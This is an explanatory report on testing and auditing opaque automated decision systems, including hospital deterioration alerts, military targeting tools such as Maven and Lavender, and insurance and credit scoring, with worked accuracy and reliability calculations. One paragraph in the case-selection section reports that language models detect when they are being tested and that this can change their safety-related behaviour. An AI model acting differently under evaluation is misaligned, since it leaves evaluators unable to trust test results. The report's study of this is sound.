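# Testing and auditing opaque automated decision systems in healthcare, defence and analytics

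## Opaque decision systems and the vocabulary of testing

An automated decision system is software whose output makes, or strongly shapes, a decision about a person, a claim or a target. Hospitals use such software to identify patients who may soon get worse, armed forces use it to propose targets, and banks, insurers and welfare offices use it to score people and claims. A system is called opaque when the people who act on its output, are affected by it or have to test it cannot find out how the software reached it, which is often the case. Testers judge an opaque system mostly by its behaviour. They run cases through it, compare the outputs with what turned out to be true, and check whether the result holds on another day or in another hospital.

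Legal definitions of automated decision systems depend on how the output is used much more than on the technique that produces it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", from hand-written rules to neural networks. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered even if an officer only sees its score before deciding. Software that applies an age limit fixed by regulation is not covered, because it doesn't replace anyone's judgment. The directive also excludes the Canadian Armed Forces and national security systems. *What's in a name?*, a survey of such definitions by the US privacy organisation EPIC, includes a similar one from Washington State that covers scores, predictions and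 recommended actions but excludes spam filters, spreadsheets and databases.

### One system from each field

In a hospital deterioration alert, software combines readings that nurses already take, such as pulse, breathing rate and blood pressure, often with laboratory results, into a single number for the risk of a serious event such as cardiac arrest or death. It alerts staff once the number passes a threshold. Some of these scores, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), are sums that a nurse can do on paper. Others, such as the current version of the American score eCART, come from machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from past records.

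The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, puts drone video, satellite images, radar and other feeds on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how computer-vision models draw a yellow box around a possible target, analysts check the label, and an algorithm then proposes and ranks the forces that could carry out the strike. Maven apparently ranked targets too in the war against Iran that began in February 2026. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates, in order of importance.

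According to the intelligence sources behind a report in Fortune (2024), Israel's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how closely their data matched those of known militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that officers set the score above which a person could become a target. In a statement reprinted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli military disputes this account, calling Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denying that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. If Lavender worked as the sources describe, it would be an automated decision system even if the military calls it a database.

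Analytics, the third field, here means scoring and ranking people or claims from data, and analysing data by machine. A credit score estimates a borrower's risk of default from their payment history, and the lender refuses applicants who miss a cut-off. A fraud score estimates the risk that a transaction or benefit claim is fraudulent, usually to choose which ones an investigator opens. Insurers have similar tools. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) describes nH Predict, which a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth used to forecast how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called it a "care-support tool", but journalists at STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the forecast, which left staff little room to decide otherwise.

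### Three sources of opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy by a company or state, the reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the nature of machine learning itself at the scale where it becomes useful. The distinction matters because disclosure helps to a different degree in each case.

Secrecy is the kind of opacity that disclosure can remove. A credit score might be a weighted sum of ten items, simple enough to work out by hand, yet opaque to the applicant until the lender discloses the weights. The disclosure need not be public. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies, training materials and documents about its internal AI review board to the other side in the nH Predict litigation. Cofone points out that the court did not ask the company to publish its source code. Canada's directive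 secures access earlier, at the time of purchase, by reserving the government's right to test a supplier's proprietary components and bring in outside auditors.

Giving the same weights to someone with no training in statistics achieves much less. A patient or a claimant's lawyer cannot use them without an expert to interpret them, so disclosure is necessary here but not sufficient. Whether an explanation is useful also depends on who is asking for it. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) quotes the philosopher Carlos Zednik's remark that there are "many Black Box Problems", one for every stakeholder. An explanation written for a manufacturer's engineers may be useless to a physician.

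A deep neural network may contain millions of numerical weights, and even someone who has them all cannot tell from them why it rated a particular scan as high risk. *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI* (Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) calls this intrinsic opacity, as distinct from the extrinsic opacity that trade secrets produce. The developer can still disclose what data went in, how often the outputs were wrong, and how the system was tested. A tester with access can also measure error rates without knowing the mechanism, so Human Rights Watch's description of machine-learning systems as closed to scrutiny by design seems too strong as a general claim. It does fit an outsider without access, which is Human Rights Watch's position with Lavender.

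The nH Predict case illustrates how much people can learn about a decision system without inspecting its model or code. According to the lawsuit, patients who appealed a denial won about nine times in ten, and fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. The first figure is not an error rate for all denials, since the people who appealed may have had the strongest cases. Medicine has long judged treatments by their effects. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. People disagree about whether this approach is enough for software or whether users also need explanations.

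### What a test can establish

Repeatability means getting the same output from the same system, input and computing set-up. Reproducibility means the result also holds when the run, training or analysis is repeated by someone else or on a different set-up. A system can have both properties and still be wrong. Quinn and colleagues recount the case of a model for triaging patients with lung infections that rated asthmatics as low risk. Asthmatics in the past records had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, and the model did not account for that treatment. Such a model could give the same dangerous answer on every run.

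A system's decisions can change between runs while its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 cases into "flag" and "no flag" and gets 900 right on each of two runs. If the 100 errors in the second run fall on different people from the 100 errors in the first, the runs disagree on 200 cases. Accuracy is exactly 90% both times, so the accuracy figure alone doesn't reveal the disagreement. The flip rate, the share of test cases whose decision changes at least once over a stated number of repeated runs, is 20% over these two runs.

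Validation means gathering evidence that a system does its intended job well enough under the conditions in which people will use it. External validation uses data from a different place or period from the data used to build the system. In a silent trial, a hospital or agency runs the system on live cases but hides the outputs from the people making the decisions. The military counterpart is the operational test, in which the intended users try the system under realistic conditions.

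An assessment of Maven depends heavily on what its "intended job" is. The most striking public measure that CSIS cites is of efficiency. In exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that could draw on more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. CSIS also holds that the platform speeds up decisions without a loss of rigour. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These findings are compatible, because the exercises measured how much work a small staff could do, not how often it chose the wrong target.

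An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria, by its developer, its user or an outsider. It may include validation, but an auditor may also look at contracts, staff training or complaints. Much of the work depends on decision records, which are the stored inputs, versions, settings, outputs and human actions needed to reconstruct one decision. Poor records make an accountability gap more likely. Such a gap exists when harm has occurred and nobody can make any party explain or answer for it.

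### A thousand patients

Two basic measures of a system's accuracy are sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 are about to become seriously ill. An alert with a sensitivity of 80% flags 40 of those 50. If its specificity is 90%, it leaves 855 of the other 950 patients unflagged and flags the remaining 95.

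| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, which here is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. A nurse who answers an alert will find an ill patient less than one time in three, even though the alert catches four-fifths of ill patients and wrongly flags only a tenth of healthy ones. Healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1, so even that tenth produces more false alarms than true ones. On a ward with 10 ill patients in 1,000, the same alert would produce 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop below 8%. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. The alert in the table classifies 89.5% of patients correctly, but a broken alert that never went off would classify 95% correctly.

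Real deterioration alerts do worse than the invented one. In *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, the threshold for moderate risk gave a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0%, or about one true alarm in eleven. Raising the threshold to the high-risk level brought the predictive value up to 14.2% and the sensitivity down to 38.6%. (The study worked with repeated readings, many for each patient, so these are not strictly shares of patients.)

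Outside medicine, people often quote a single accuracy figure without saying which of these quantities they mean. Fortune reports that Israeli intelligence knew Lavender was only 90% accurate in identifying militants, and that its list at one point held as many as 37,000 people. If 90% of the people listed were militants, about 3,700 were not. If Lavender listed 90% of all militants, the figure doesn't determine how many people on the list were not militants.

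Every figure in the table also depends on where the hospital sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also flags more healthy ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged at each possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A score that ranks every ill patient above every healthy one has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5.

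*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters. The AUC ranged from 0.757 for the Modified Early Warning Score, an older and simple score, to 0.895 for eCART. The Epic Deterioration Index, from the medical-records company Epic, scored 0.808. But at one of the seven campuses, the Epic index scored 0.727 and the Modified Early Warning Score 0.736, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. A buyer at that campus who relied on the overall figures would have wrongly expected the Epic index to perform better than the older score.

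Since the AUC averages over all thresholds and ignores how common the illness is, a ward cannot use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect. When the researchers set thresholds that gave all six scores the same sensitivity, the positive predictive values were still low, ranging from 6.3% for the Epic index to 17.3% for eCART. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations*, an overview of reviews, reports an AUC of about 0.71 and a specificity of about 0.55 for NEWS in predicting which patients with infections will need intensive care. At that specificity, the alert would go off for nearly half of the patients who never needed intensive care.

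### Why these systems are hard to test

All of these measures require a stable system and a supply of cases with known outcomes, and a tester may have neither. The same input can give different outputs on different runs, because of deliberate randomness or small differences in computer arithmetic, so running the test cases only once may mislead. A developer who rebuilds a model can end up with one that is nearly as accurate but decides individual cases differently; the existence of several such models is called predictive multiplicity. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it is used on, as when a model built on hospital inpatients is used in a community clinic. The worst failures may be too harmful to provoke on purpose, or too rare to appear in a test. If a system fails once in 10,000 cases, a test on 1,000 has about a 90% chance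 of showing no failure. The output also usually goes through a person, so performance, as Hatherley and colleagues argue, depends as much on how people respond as on what the software produces. A test of the software alone would miss problems in that response, such as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems used in the war had largely performed as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

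## Stating the claim to be tested and choosing the test cases

"The system works" is too vague to test, because no result would clearly count against it. A testable claim states which decision the output will shape, which people or objects it covers, which version of the software it applies to, what the system has to beat, how often it may be wrong, and how bad each kind of error is. For the ward alert in the invented group of 1,000 patients, the claim might be:

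> On adult medical wards, version 3.2 of the alert flags at least 80% of the patients who will die or enter intensive care within 24 hours, raises at most 100 false alarms per 1,000 patients, and misses fewer ill patients than the paper score that nurses use now. The hospital considers one missed patient as bad as 20 false alarms.

The claim includes the version number because repairs can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that most mathematical models of debugging assume that every fix succeeds, whereas a real fix may make the software worse, with no limit to how much. Only a long run without failures restores confidence, so a hospital that installs version 3.3 can't simply carry over the results for 3.2.

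A system should be compared with whatever people would do without it. Because surgeons make mistakes fairly often, even a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the risk to patients, as Littlewood and Strigini note. An alert that does no better than the paper score may only add cost.

An error rate also needs a unit. Engineers count failures per hour for software that controls a process continuously, and failures per demand for a safety device such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. Most decision systems resemble the shutdown device, since someone submits a case and gets an answer, but a ward alert that recalculates every hour does not. If the alert wrongly flags 1% of healthy patients' readings, and the errors are independent, about 21% of healthy patients will set it off at least once over a day.

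Whether an error rate is tolerable depends on how many decisions the system makes. Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that this still leaves a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A benefits agency that scores two million claims a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes 2,000 wrong decisions annually.

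### Putting a price on each error

The alert in the invented hospital missed 10 ill patients and raised 95 false alarms. Suppose a rival product misses 20 and raises only 38. Which product is better depends on how bad a missed patient is compared with a false alarm. If one missed patient is as bad as k false alarms, the total harm is 10k + 95 for the first product and 20k + 38 for the second, so the first is better whenever k is above 5.7. At the hospital's stated value of k = 20, the totals are 295 and 438.

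The same number, k, determines where to set the threshold. If a patient has a probability p of being ill, the expected harm of alerting is 1 − p false alarms, and the expected harm of not alerting is equivalent to kp false alarms. Alerting is better when kp is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/(k + 1). If k is 20, the hospital should alert at any risk above 4.8%. This only works if the score is an accurate probability, so that about 5% of patients with a score of 5% become ill.

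Choosing k is a value judgement that the organisation that will use the system must make before testing starts. Military buyers may choose differently from civilian ones. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil systems. Protection from an enemy tends to require advanced technology rather than the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against a system's own faults.

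### When the target variable is the wrong one

A claim can be precise and still concern the wrong quantity. For example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that American health systems use to select patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race as an input.

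The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital's system automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for consideration.

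The software predicted spending well but measured illness badly. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so the same score meant roughly the same cost. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues attributed the gap to unequal spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients, so a model that predicted spending more accurately would be more certain to underrate their illness. Poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors are likely reasons for the lower spending.

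The study's most quoted result is that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure comes from a simulated swap. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, and stopped when the two groups at the margin were equally ill. No retrained model produced a list like that. When the team did train new models, on a random two-thirds of the data, and checked them on the remaining third, the change was smaller, though still large:

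| What the model predicted | Share of all spending in its top 3% of patients | Share of all chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients but made the prediction of spending somewhat worse. Doctors had made little difference. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that drawing patients at random from each score band would have given.

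The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same problem, so it wasn't limited to one hospital. Changing only the training target, to one that combined health and spending, reduced one measure of the bias by 84%, from 48,772 excess chronic conditions among Black patients to 7,758.

Chronic conditions are a better target than spending, but they are still a proxy. The programme is meant for the patients who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the sickest patients, but the study did not test this. Patients with poor access to doctors may also have fewer of their illnesses on record.

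The researchers exposed the fault in this software with an ordinary calibration test, which they ran against illness rather than spending. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a paper on how health data represent patients, holds that a conventional validity check would have cleared the software, which is true of a check against spending. The practical lesson is to test the system against a second measure of what the decision is for, preferably one that the developer did not use. A small sample can be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared the three possible targets on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records, and could still identify the least biased.

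The same question arises outside medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing software that predicts recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look, and hiring software that predicts supervisors' ratings, which may reflect their prejudices.

### Choosing the cases

To estimate how often a system will fail in use, a tester needs cases that resemble its future workload. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of any prediction from test results, and they add that software's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. They knew of no way to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, but software can handle two situations correctly and fail on one that lies between them.

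Developers commonly set aside a random part of their records for testing, as Obermeyer's team did. This is a fair way to compare three targets within one hospital, but it doesn't show how a model would perform in another hospital or five years later, because both parts of the data share the same equipment, coding habits and treatment policies. Testing that requires cases from a later period and from a place that supplied no training data. Each patient's records should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set, since a model may otherwise score well because it was trained on other records from the same patients.

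Subgroups need more cases than a random sample usually gives them. In the invented group, the alert caught 40 of 50 ill patients, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 66% to 90%. If a minority accounts for five of those 50 patients and the alert catches four, its sensitivity for that minority is again 80%, but the interval runs from 28% to 99%, which is too wide to be evidence of equal treatment. The relevant groups aren't always demographic. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* cites a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury all counted as predictors. These have little to do with stroke but identify people who use a lot of health care, so a tester should look separately at patients who rarely see a doctor.

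A random sample will miss some rare situations in which an error would be very serious, such as an unusual drug interaction, an ambulance near a military target, or a claimant whose records the agency has merged with someone else's. The tester has to collect or construct such cases deliberately and report on them separately, because mixing them into the main sample distorts the error rates. For example, if half the cases in a test set are ill patients, an alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 89%. On the invented ward, where one patient in 20 was ill, the figure for the same alert was 30%.

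The reference labels, meaning the recorded "right answers", may be wrong too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters differ in accuracy between racial groups, and that a recorded diagnosis partly reflects the judgement and resources of the clinician who made it. Even a few bad labels matter when the condition is rare. Suppose the records wrongly list 2% of the 950 healthy patients as ill. That adds 19 false cases to the 50 real ones, and a perfect alert would appear to have a sensitivity of only 72%. Faulty labels can also make a model look better than it is, which is more dangerous. A model trained on them may reproduce their faults, and a test against similar labels would count those faults as correct answers. A benefits agency, for example, knows the truth only about the claims its investigators opened. Any fraud they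 have never looked for is labelled honest in the test set. Having two experts label the cases independently will expose disagreements, but it won't correct an error they share.

Distribution shift makes even a well-chosen sample go out of date. A tester can prepare for foreseeable changes, such as a new scanner, a different season or a revised benefit rule, by including cases from each condition and stating in the claim which conditions it covers. The test results, however good, don't support any claim about other conditions.

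Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the 12 language models they examined could distinguish test transcripts from real ones, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.89. It is harder to establish whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, but Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internal signal of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) also report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model because its output so often included remarks about being tested.

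### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a system passes every one of n test cases. Its failure rate p could still be above zero. If the cases are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system passes all n test cases, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is roughly 3/n. After 100 clean cases, the exact limit is 2.95% and the approximation gives 3%.

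Solving the rule for n gives the number of test cases needed. The last column of the table below uses the corresponding limit for a test with exactly one failure, which is about 4.7/n.

| Claimed maximum failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

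A hospital or a bank can assemble 3,000 test cases, but assembling three million is much harder, mainly because someone has to establish the right answer for each one. At two minutes per case, three million cases would take 100,000 hours, or more than 50 years of one person's full-time work.

The rule can also set the limit too low, because it makes three assumptions. The first is that the cases are independent. If 3,000 records come from 300 patients, and the system tends to get all of a patient's records right or all of them wrong, the records provide closer to 300 cases' worth of evidence, and the limit is about 1%. Repeated runs on one case don't count as new cases. The second assumption is that the tester notices every failure. If the checks catch only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The third is that the test cases come from the same mixture as the cases in use, which is why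 testers have to choose the cases before they calculate the limit.

### Butler and Finelli on extreme reliability

This arithmetic makes it impractical to confirm very low failure rates in flight software by testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a 10-hour flight. Software that only just met this standard would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

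The two NASA researchers then looked for shortcuts. One was to record how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Engineers find the early bugs quickly because they cause frequent failures, while the remaining bugs almost never cause any. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in the tests of a military-style command and control system, where nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

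Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote, so that the system fails only when two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testing also cannot establish independence at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that would fail together once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent, but actually do so once in 10 million. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure at either rate.

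The same objection applies to the popular safeguard of having a second model check the first. Two models trained on the same hospital's records could both rate asthmatics as low risk, as the lung-infection model described earlier did, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that the rating is correct.

The rest of the argument applies less directly to decision systems. Flight software handles 10 or more inputs every second, so even a tiny failure rate per input adds up over a flight. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the one-in-a-billion standard requires 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. But they warn that checking whether an answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it, which is the usual difficulty with medical and military cases.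 Most decision systems also have much lower reliability targets. If nine out of ten of a system's alerts are wrong, it does not need a test of ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli's result matters for rare, catastrophic errors, such as a fatal drug recommendation or a strike on a hospital, for which a buyer may want a rate of one in a million or lower.

### What other evidence can add

The usual reply is that nobody relies on testing alone. Prior experience, simulation and arguments from design can each supply some of the evidence, although each needs its own assumptions.

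Prior evidence is the easiest to quantify. In the simplest Bayesian calculation, earlier experience equivalent to m clean cases changes the upper limit from about 3/n to about 3/(n + m). An insurer with 3,000 clean tests who wants to claim a failure rate of one in a million would need earlier experience equivalent to another 2,997,000 clean cases. A long record of use might supply that, but only if the software, the population and the use have stayed the same and someone would have noticed the failures. Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for systematic checking because, as in the nH Predict case, most affected people may never appeal.

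Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on the debate after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They point out that confidence in the results then depends on the accuracy of the simulator and of whatever decides which answers are correct. Three million simulated cases without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate in the simulator, but that limit applies on a ward or a battlefield only if the simulated cases have the right mixture of complications, including ones the programmers did not think of. This is especially hard for armed forces to check because they can stage few live trials to compare with the simulator.

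Littlewood and Strigini want testers to express doubts about a simulator as probabilities, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a tester is 99% sure that the simulator is sound, and believes that if it were unsound, the true failure rate would be one in 1,000. The chance of failure on the next real case is then at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. Running more simulated cases cannot lower that minimum unless it also reduces the doubt about the simulator.

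Design arguments are meant to rule out a failure in advance. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend building life-critical systems with few interacting components and simple failure behaviour, so that engineers can analyse them mathematically. This can work well for the software around an opaque model. An insurer could program its system to approve claims automatically but never to deny one, and an engineer could prove that the rule holds, so the tester would no longer have to estimate the rate of automatic denials. The proof would not cover decisions made by staff, however. If managers hold employees to the model's forecast, as they reportedly did with nH Predict, employees may deny claims to match it.

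Design arguments are much weaker for the model itself. A mathematical proof needs an exact statement of the correct output, and no such statement exists for "this patient will get worse" or "this man is a militant". Chen, Bastani and Tsao made a related point about an older kind of AI in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (1995). They argued that a planning program may fail because of the way such programs work, even after its engineers have removed every bug.

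Developers also appeal to good engineering practice. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, prescribes stricter practices for more critical software. It also recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful work is evidence that software may contain no faults, rather than evidence that its failure rate is below some number. They complain that the industry has collected little data on whether the recommended practices work, or even on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Developers can't realistically claim that a model is free of faults when errors are a normal part of its operation.

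In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all these kinds of evidence supports stronger claims than any one kind alone, but not claims of ultra-high reliability for complex software. They have since rejected the fixed limits that others attribute to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. An organisation whose evidence falls short of its requirement can keep the system out of use or openly accept a weaker requirement, perhaps only for the first period of operation. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting a weaker requirement as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they object to engineers making that decision without disclosing it, by claiming more than their evidence supports.

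## Why the same input can give a different output

The 3/n limit for a test without failures assumes that a case the system has passed once will pass again. That is true of a score calculated on paper or a fixed formula, but a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can get a case right one day and the same case wrong the next. Developers build such models into decision systems, for example to pick a diagnosis code from a doctor's notes or recommend whether an insurer should pay a claim. A tester who gets two different answers to the same case should rule out simple causes first, because an edited prompt is much easier to find than a rounding difference inside a chip.

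### Sampling, updates, prompts and tools

The most common cause is deliberate random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "approve" 70% and "refer" 30%. At T = 1 these figures stay the same, and two runs disagree 42% of the time. At T = 0.5, "approve" rises to 84%, and two runs disagree 26% of the time. At T = 0 the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random generator, can also make the draws repeat, but Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*,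 warn that this isn't always enough. If the answers still vary at temperature 0, there is another cause besides sampling.

The supplier may also have changed the model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that cloud providers can put a new version behind an old name without telling anyone. It adds that OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" outputs for identical requests, and returns a code called the system fingerprint to help customers track changes on its side. Testers can also look for updates by sending the same reference cases every day. An update tends to cause a lasting change from one date onward, while the numerical causes described below produce some variation every day. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that compared outputs in this way to detect whether a provider had switched to a cheaper or less precise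 version.

The user's question is only part of what the model receives. The surrounding software adds instructions and often documents it has looked up, so the prompt changes if someone edits a policy document or the search returns its results in a different order. The prompt template that Yuan and colleagues used for Meta's Llama 3.1 also includes a line for today's date, so a live system that filled it in automatically would send a different prompt each day. The tester should therefore save the full text sent to the model on each run and compare the copies character by character.

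Settings around the model can have an even larger effect. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one model on 1,319 school mathematics problems with different limits on answer length. The model scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off almost every answer before the result. Verma also scored one stored set of answers with three rules for finding the final number in the text, and accuracy ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%.

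Some systems let the model call tools, such as a database search, and use the reply in the next step. A different reply, or a different choice of tool, can change the later steps. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, cite studies in which repeated runs diverged early but sometimes reached the same result. They also cite an experiment on regulated tasks in which forcing the choice of tool and checking the final output had mixed effects on repeatability. In most configurations, checking the model's plan against a fixed format before it called any tool removed the remaining variation. To find out whether tools are the cause, a tester can store the tool replies from one run and reuse them in the next.

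### Hardware, software and rounding

If the answers still differ, the cause probably lies in the computing set-up. Zhu, Thai and colleagues point out in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) that data centres often contain several generations and makes of graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. Two identical requests may therefore run on different hardware. The serving software, which receives requests and runs the model on the chips, can also change the answer. Verma cites a survey in which one model's accuracy on the school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving products when only the software changed. Some of that variation came from default settings that a user could correct, and the rest came from numerical differences.

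Numerical differences arise because computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts from the left, 1.00 + 0.004 is 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 is 1.008, which rounds to 1.01:

(1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 = 1.00

1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) = 1.01

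Rounded addition, unlike ordinary addition, is not associative, which means that grouping the numbers differently can change the result. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, Horace He took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results, all extremely close to zero. A language model performs long sums of this kind at every step, and different chips and programs may group the numbers differently.

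The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. BF16 and FP16 both store a number in 16 bits, but BF16 keeps fewer digits to cover a wider range of sizes. FP32 uses 32 bits. Just above 1, the gap between neighbouring numbers is about 0.008 in BF16, 0.001 in FP16 and 0.0000001 in FP32. Both 16-bit formats therefore store 1.00012 as 1.

Zhu and colleagues traced most of the error to rounding between kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU. Most of the arithmetic inside a kernel already uses 32 bits, but the software rounds the result to 16 bits before passing it to the next kernel. This can magnify a tiny difference. For example, a 32-bit sum of 1.003906 rounds to 1 in BF16, but 1.003907 rounds to 1.0078, so two runs that differed by one part in a million now differ by nearly 1%.

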